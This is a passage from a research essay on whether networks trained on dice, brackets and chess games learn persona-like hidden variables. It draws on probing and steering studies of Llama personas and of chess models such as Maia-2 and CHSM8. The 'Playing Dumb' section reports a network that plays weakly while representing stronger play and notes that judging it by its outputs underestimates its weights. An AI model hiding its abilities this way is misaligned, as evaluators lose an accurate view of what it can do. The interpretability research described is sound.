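Each of these sequences came from a single source. A network trained on them can adjust its predictions to a different die in a new sequence without any change to its weights, but nothing in its training would lead it to predict a switch within a sequence. After 100 rolls of die A, even an ideal observer with the same experience would typically need about 120 rolls of the fair die to bring the odds between the two dice back to even. To predict a play well, a language model must adjust faster, because the next speaker may have only one line.

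*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested a hidden setting that changes. A Gemma model wrote ordinary-looking text while a program steered it along one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. The program kept each direction for about 20 tokens on average, then switched to one of its two neighbors. Jerpelea trained a small transformer from scratch on 400,000 of these documents.

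A linear readout of the new network's activations identified the current direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing and 76 percent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. For another network, trained on text whose direction jumped to any of the other seven at random, the readout reached 52 percent on the same documents. The two networks did equally well before the first change in each document, which suggests that the new network had learned which directions tend to follow which.

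These documents come indirectly from human writing, unlike dice rolls, but the experiment adds evidence that a network can track a hidden setting even when the setting only slightly affects the text and everything else in it varies too.

### Three personas in a chatbot

Researchers have also looked for this geometry in models trained on ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 13 groups of features in Gemma-2-9B that might represent posteriors, but only a few passed a test of whether the mixture predicted anything its individual features did not. The paper calls this preliminary evidence.

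Yan and colleagues gave 12 language models examples of simple word tasks, such as translating into French or finding antonyms. In 11 of the models, the activations moved from the center of a triangle toward the corner for the correct task, as they had for the Markov chains.

They then applied the method to personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using data from Bigelow and colleagues' study of how examples change a chatbot's persona. The prompt listed up to 128 first-person statements by someone who was psychopathic, interested in science, or agreeable. One psychopathic statement was "I have what it takes to get to the top". The prompt ended by asking for another statement, and the researchers read the activations at that point. They had made the three task vectors from a separate set of statements.

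| Psychopathic statements in the prompt | Weight on psychopathy | *R*² of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to about 0.95, and results were similar for the other two personas and for a Qwen model. Yan and colleagues call this evidence qualitative because nobody knows the correct posterior for a persona in a pretrained model. They haven't tested whether steering with these task vectors changes what the model writes, but in a question-and-answer version with five personas, the weights had a 0.92 correlation with the chatbot's answers.

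The weights may not be posteriors, since they rise very slowly. Suppose each statement is three times as likely to come from the psychopathic speaker as from either of the others. Four statements should then raise the probability that the speaker is psychopathic to 81/83, or about 98 percent, but the measured weight was 0.50. The high weight after 128 statements is also less surprising because the researchers made each task vector from prompts containing 128 statements by the same kind of speaker, so a new prompt of that length and kind should produce similar activations.

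Yan and colleagues also mixed psychopathic and scientific statements in prompts of 32 statements. The weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathic statements, which they take as a sign that the model can represent intermediate states of belief. But a posterior over which single persona wrote all 32 statements wouldn't rise linearly. Under the assumption above, and if scientific statements are equally strong evidence for the scientific speaker, 24 psychopathic statements and 8 scientific ones would favor the psychopath by 3¹⁶ to 1, or about 43 million to 1.

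The weight seems closer to measuring how much psychopathic material the prompt contains. That might be sensible for the model to track, since one person can be both a psychopath and interested in science, while no die is both A and B. The measurement might also reflect vocabulary more than character, since the pattern was clearest at layer 6 of 32 in Llama and at the first layer in Qwen, where a model has done little more than combine information about the words.

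### Where the picture breaks down

The order of dice rolls doesn't matter. A six, a six and a three support die A as much as a three, a six and a six, so an observer can forget the individual rolls and keep only the posterior. With a Markov chain, the observer needs only the posterior and the current token.

Yan and colleagues chose a fourth kind of data to break this pattern. Each source was one of the 16,796 strings of 20 brackets in which every opening bracket is later closed, as in the shorter string "(()())". A program scattered the string's brackets, in order, through a long sequence of random digits. A bracket can close one that opened much earlier, so a network that retains only the last few brackets may fail to track the structure.

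The network's activations contained far more than the number of brackets still open, which would be an obvious short summary of the sequence. Among sequences with the same number of open brackets, 58 to 84 percent of the variation in the activations remained, depending on the layer. Among sequences with exactly the same brackets so far, only about 3 percent remained. After seven brackets, a probe identified with 98.6 percent accuracy which of 35 possible beginnings the network had been given. The activations didn't settle into a stable state for each source, so there was no task vector to extract.

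A long memory isn't enough to cause this failure. For Markov chains in which the next token depends on the last ten, the mixture still described the activations well once the researchers took all ten into account. Even when a process has unlimited memory, an observer may need to remember very little. Riechers and colleagues describe a process in which the number of ones between two zeros is always even. The last zero may be arbitrarily far back, but an observer only has to remember whether the number of ones since then is odd or even.

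The bracket data may have a fairly short summary too. If all 16,796 strings were equally common, the number of brackets so far and the number still open would be enough to predict the next bracket as well as possible. The exact sequence would help only if the training data contained only some of the strings, because the network could then rule out the others. The failure may therefore have as much to do with which strings the network was trained on, or how it stored them, as with brackets in general.

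Predicting a human character is like predicting both dice rolls and brackets. The honesty of the man selling his watch outside the station is like the loading of a die, because a network can keep the odds that he is a crook and forget his exact words. But he has also said that his mother is ill. If the buyer returns an hour later and asks after her, he can't say she died years ago unless the author wants him to be caught. To predict his answer, the network has to remember the particular lie, as it would an open bracket, as well as the fact that he lies.

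Promises, debts and grudges have the same structure as brackets, because they open early in a story and may close much later. The statements in the persona experiment could have come in any order, so they tested only the parts of a character that, like a die's probabilities, can be inferred without knowing the order of events. A language model may not need to fit the other parts into a compact persona representation, since attention lets it look up what a character said about his mother when the subject comes up again. Some traits fall in between. A vengeful man may behave like a patient one until somebody insults him, and from then on the insult matters more than the total of his kind and unkind remarks.

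### What a die lacks

Without learning from language or human authors, the dice and Markov chain networks do well on three of the five tests for a persona. They infer their source from unlabeled data, the same weights can predict any of several sources, and their internal state represents the posterior in a form that researchers can read and set.

It is less clear that one hidden setting governs many behaviors. A die's loading determines the probabilities of all six faces, but a die has only one behavior, rolling. A Markov chain is a slightly better example. Suppose one chain tends to follow a 1 with a 4 and a 5 with a 2. A network that recognizes the chain from what follows its 1s can predict what will follow the first 5. But it can do this because both patterns appeared together in training, and it might have memorized them as an arbitrary pair.

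Predicting what a source will do in a new kind of situation requires more than recognizing the source. If a gambler in a story plays with loaded dice, a reader may infer that he cheats and suspect that he also marks his cards, even if no card game has come up yet. A loaded die's rolls are evidence only about its further rolls. Joshi and colleagues' network did extend an agent's behavior to a new operator, but it was given the agent's name. None of these experiments with dice, chains or arithmetic agents has had a network recognize an unnamed source and then predict what it will do in a kind of situation where the training data never showed it.

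## Do chess models contain different players?

Unlike a die, a chess player has to choose moves in positions that may never have occurred before. If a player tends to overlook attacks on their own pieces, that habit helps predict their moves in new positions. Chess is a useful middle case between dice and prose because people produce the moves, but a game record is just a list of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3".

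Chess players' strength is easy to measure with Elo ratings, which go up when a player wins and down when they lose. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75 percent of the time. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) gives the normal range as about 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals.

### Estimating skill from the moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers (25 million and 50 million weights) from scratch on 16 million games from the website Lichess. They learned to predict the game records one character at a time. The records contained only moves, not ratings, but knowing the players' strength helps with prediction, because a beginner is more likely to leave a piece undefended.

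Both networks learned to make legal moves more than 99 percent of the time. All 100 sampled games differed from every training game by the tenth turn, so the networks weren't just repeating games from the training data.

Karvonen then trained linear probes on the networks' activations between turns 25 and 35 to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The best probes were right 90.5 percent of the time for the larger network and 88.6 percent for the smaller one. Probes on networks with random weights were right about 70 percent of the time. Even a random network's activations retain some information about its input, and the games of weak and strong players probably differ in superficial ways, so only the remaining 20 points or so of accuracy come from training.

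Leaving out the players in the middle also made the task easier. When the probe estimated exact ratings, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a random network.

Karvonen steered the networks with a skill vector, made in the same way as a persona vector, from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The networks then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300. The win rates count a draw as half a win.

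| Network and starting position | No steering | Steered toward strong play | Steered toward weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Although the steered networks still made legal moves more than 98 percent of the time, their lower win rates are weak evidence on their own, because many kinds of interference could make a network play badly. It would be much harder to make a network play better by accident.

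The improvement was largest after random moves. Karvonen suggests that a random opening looks like a game between weak players, so the network plays weak moves even though it can play better. The skill probe classified 99.4 percent of these games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. But the probe was trained on human games, so it may have been reacting to how strange the positions were. The same thing seems to happen when a language model answers poorly until someone asks how a super-smart AI would respond.

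These networks do better than the dice networks on the five tests for a persona. Skill affects moves throughout the game, the networks infer it from unlabeled records, the same weights can play well or badly, and steering changes how well they play. The networks also apply their estimate of a player's skill to positions that are missing from the training data. This is only a modest extension, since the training data includes weak players in every common type of position. Games that begin with random moves are closer to a new kind of situation, but the win rates don't show whether the network made the same mistakes there as real weak players would.

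Skill is also only one trait. Two players with the same rating can have very different styles, and this experiment can't show whether the networks distinguish between them.

### Weak moves from a network that can find better ones

Skill is easier to study if the experimenter can set it directly. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a network called Maia-2 to predict the move that a person with a given rating would make, including mistakes. Maia-2 receives the current position and both players' ratings, grouped into 11 bands. It doesn't receive the earlier moves, so it can't estimate the players' skill from how they have played.

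Before Maia-2, researchers trained a separate network for each rating band. Those networks often predicted that players at one level would find the right move and slightly better players would miss it. With these networks, the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in only 1 percent of sampled positions, compared with 27 percent for Maia-2. Learning from all the players together seems to have given Maia-2 something closer to a single scale of skill.

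Zhang and colleagues built a similar scale into their chess model, Allie. It represents a rating *k* as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for very weak play and one for very strong play:

*e*ₖ = *γ* *e*_weak + (1 − *γ*) *e*_strong, where *γ* = (3000 − *k*)/2500

A rating of 1750 is therefore halfway between them. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, a version of Allie that searched a few moves ahead came within 49 points of its opponents' strength on average. But Allie started from GPT-2's weights, so unlike Karvonen's networks, it had some earlier training on prose.

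When Maia-2 plays like a beginner, it might fail to represent that a knight is under attack, or it might represent the attack and still choose a beginner's move. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish these possibilities in *Playing Dumb*. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating but found the best move at higher ratings. A move counted as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move.

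They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, or whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The probes were right about 96 percent of the time on average at every rating, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Probes trained at the highest rating still scored about 93 percent at the lowest. Maia-2 therefore represents these facts about the board even when its moves don't reflect them.

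Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into a choice of move. They kept the rest of the network fixed, so the new layer could use only information already there. In a separate experiment, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features related to the relevant concept, then strengthened those features without changing the network's weights. The table gives the share of positions in which the network chose the best move.

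| Rating given to Maia-2 | Original network | Features strengthened | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Strengthening random features raised accuracy in the lowest band to only 16.3 percent. When the researchers retrained the output layer using only activations from the highest rating, accuracy in the lowest band still reached 80.0 percent.

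These results suggest that a network can produce a weak character while representing much more than the character acts on. This fits janus's account of how a simulator can write incompetent characters. Anyone who judged Maia-2 by its moves at a low rating would greatly underestimate what the same weights can do.

The network's design may explain part of the result. Maia-2 processes the board before the rating has any effect. Whether a knight is under attack doesn't depend on who is playing, so the early layers can work this out once for all ratings. The 172 concepts also cover only the current board, not plans several moves long. Tang and colleagues found that a more complex judgment, the overall evaluation of the position, did vary with the rating in Maia-2's activations. The network may represent the same pieces and threats for every player but evaluate who is winning differently.

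The retraining also helped the network somewhat. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using positions where the best move dealt with that concept. A layer trained on threats to one square can learn to respond to those threats, whereas a real player first has to notice which of many facts matters. When tested on positions involving other concepts, the new layers did worse than the original layer in every band except the lowest. The 82.8 percent figure therefore shows that the information was available, but not that the weak player contained a fully formed strong one.

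Maia-2 does poorly on the test of inference because the experimenter always supplies the rating. It does apply that rating to new positions, and changing the rating changes the moves without changing any weights. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models produce weak characters in the same way.

### Asking for a style

*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a chess model that takes instructions in ordinary English. Its network first learned from 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800. Language models then described how people had played in about 30 million cases, and fine-tuning taught the network to match its moves to these descriptions.

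Many of the instructions work. In games against Stockfish, CHSM8 normally castles on the queen's side, the less common way of moving the king to safety, in only 13 percent of games, but it does so in 94 percent with the prompt "castle queenside and storm the enemy king with your pawns". When told to trade queens as early as possible, it trades them within each side's first 20 moves in 66 percent of games, compared with 23 percent without a prompt.

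A description can also affect behavior that it doesn't mention. When told to attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material, CHSM8 traded queens early in only 8 percent of games. The prompt didn't mention queens, but players who want to attack tend to keep theirs. The network has apparently learned that these habits go together, just as a language model can learn that a cautious clerk will probably also be formal.

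But CHSM8 doesn't play worse when told to play badly. Badanin tested an early version with eight prompts for weak play and eight for strong play. Its ratings ranged from 1778 to 1839 with the weak prompts and from 1765 to 1836 with the strong ones, compared with 1828 without a prompt. Every description in the fine-tuning data was of a player rated at least 2200, so no example linked a request for weak play to weak moves. The finished model has the same limitation.

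The network can play worse. The prompt to attack at all costs lowered the finished model's rating by 150 points, probably because the model sacrificed pieces without calculating whether the attack would work. But CHSM8 lacks a connection between the words "play badly" and the moves of bad players. The characters a prompt can produce are therefore limited by which descriptions and behaviors occurred together in training. Novels, forums and school essays give a language model many examples of people who are described as incompetent and then behave incompetently.

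The names of famous players had only a small effect. Badanin took about 1,000 games by each of 20 top players and gave CHSM8 either the right player's name or another's. Its top move matched the player's move 55.5 percent of the time with the right name and 53.7 percent with the wrong one. The right name improved the match for all 20 players, so the model has learned something about each of them. Badanin attributes the small difference to how similarly top players move. Novelists describing the same event would probably be much easier to tell apart than top chess players.

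CHSM8 does well on the tests of whether it can switch styles and whether one setting governs many behaviors. But the style comes from the prompt, so these experiments don't test whether CHSM8 can infer a style from moves. They also don't look for a representation of style in its activations. And because CHSM8 depends on language models for its descriptions and for processing prompts, it can't show what a network would learn without language.

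### Learning without human games

Marks and colleagues argue that when a chess network starts from random weights and learns only by playing against itself, its goal-directed behavior is "necessarily shoggoth-like rather than persona-like", because it had no pretraining to provide characters. This is true by definition if a persona has to come from pretraining data. The five tests instead check whether one self-play network can contain several players and switch between them.

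A chess model trained by ordinary self-play has little need to represent different players. The same network plays both sides and is trained to win on each, so it can store its style in its weights as a constant, just as a network trained on rolls of a single loaded die can store that die's bias.

Weakening a self-play program doesn't turn it into a weak human player either. Tang and colleagues compared how well different programs predicted human moves, including versions of the self-play program Leela at three strengths, labeled 1500, 2200 and 3200. For the weakest group of human players, all three versions matched about 40 percent of the moves, while Maia-2 matched 52 percent. Human mistakes have a pattern that Maia-2 learned from human games and that weakening Leela did not reproduce. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) likewise reports that the usual ways of weakening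 chess programs don't make them play like people at a particular level.

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, gave a self-play network a reason to develop different players. They modified AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-play program, so that one network could play as any of ten players, depending on a number in its input. Player 0 received a reward only for good results. The others also received a reward for reaching different positions from the most similar other player. The strength of this second reward depended on a factor of

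1 − (*d*/ℓ₀)³

where *d* is the difference between the two players' typical piece positions and ℓ₀ is the difference the researchers wanted. The factor is positive when the players are too similar, 0 when *d* equals ℓ₀, and negative when they are too different. This encouraged variety without letting the players become so unusual that they stopped playing good chess.

The players developed different habits. Player 5 liked to advance the pawn in front of its king's knight and put a bishop behind it. Player 3 castled later than the others and occasionally on the queen's side. But the differences were limited. Across 3,233 standard opening positions, the players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when they searched as much as they had in training. The variety was still useful because different players were better in different openings, and choosing among them made the program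 50 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero.

This weakens the contrast that Marks and colleagues draw. Player 5's preference belongs to player 5 and not to the network as a whole, since the same network plays differently when given a different number. The distinction between a network and its characters can therefore apply without any human data. Unlike dice, these players all try to win, and most also have preferences about how to win.

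They still fall well short of a human character. The reward was based on where the pieces stood and whether castling was still possible, so the differences in pawns and castling are largely what was rewarded. A habit that wasn't rewarded would be better evidence of a consistent style. Different players solved different chess puzzles, but so did ordinary AlphaZero networks that started from different random weights. The network also never has to infer which player it is, because the input specifies this. When it plans ahead, it assumes that its opponent is the same player.

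*Simplex Neural Population Learning* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network can learn to infer its opponent's strategy without training on human games. One of the games in the paper was goofspiel, in which players secretly bid cards to win point cards. Suppose the point cards are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, in that order, and your opponent always bids the card equal to the point card's value. You can bid your 1 against the 5, then your 5, 4, 3 and 2 against the rest, and win 10 to 5. These bids might lose against an opponent with a different strategy.

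Liu and colleagues trained a single network to play a population of strategies for the bidding game goofspiel. The first strategy bid at random, and each new one learned to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. The network also learned to play against any mixture of these opponents, given only each opponent's starting probability. Players in this version of the game see who won each card but not the other player's bid. The researchers found that the network used the results so far to estimate which opponent it was facing.

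Here, one network can play different strategies and work out which of them its opponent is using. This is close to how a persona works, although the training data contains no language or human behavior. However, the network estimates its opponent's strategy to beat that opponent, not to continue playing as it, and a strategy for five cards is too simple to show much character.

A chess experiment could test both abilities together. The ten players from Zahavy and colleagues could play millions of games against one another, and a new network like Karvonen's could train on the game records with the players' numbers removed. Researchers could then train a probe to identify the player and check whether steering toward player 5 made the network play that player's favorite bishop move. They could also run each player to estimate its move probabilities, and use these to estimate the correct posterior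 over players, as they can with dice. If the new network tracked that posterior and continued each player's habits in unfamiliar positions, it would have learned to recognize and imitate different players without any human games.
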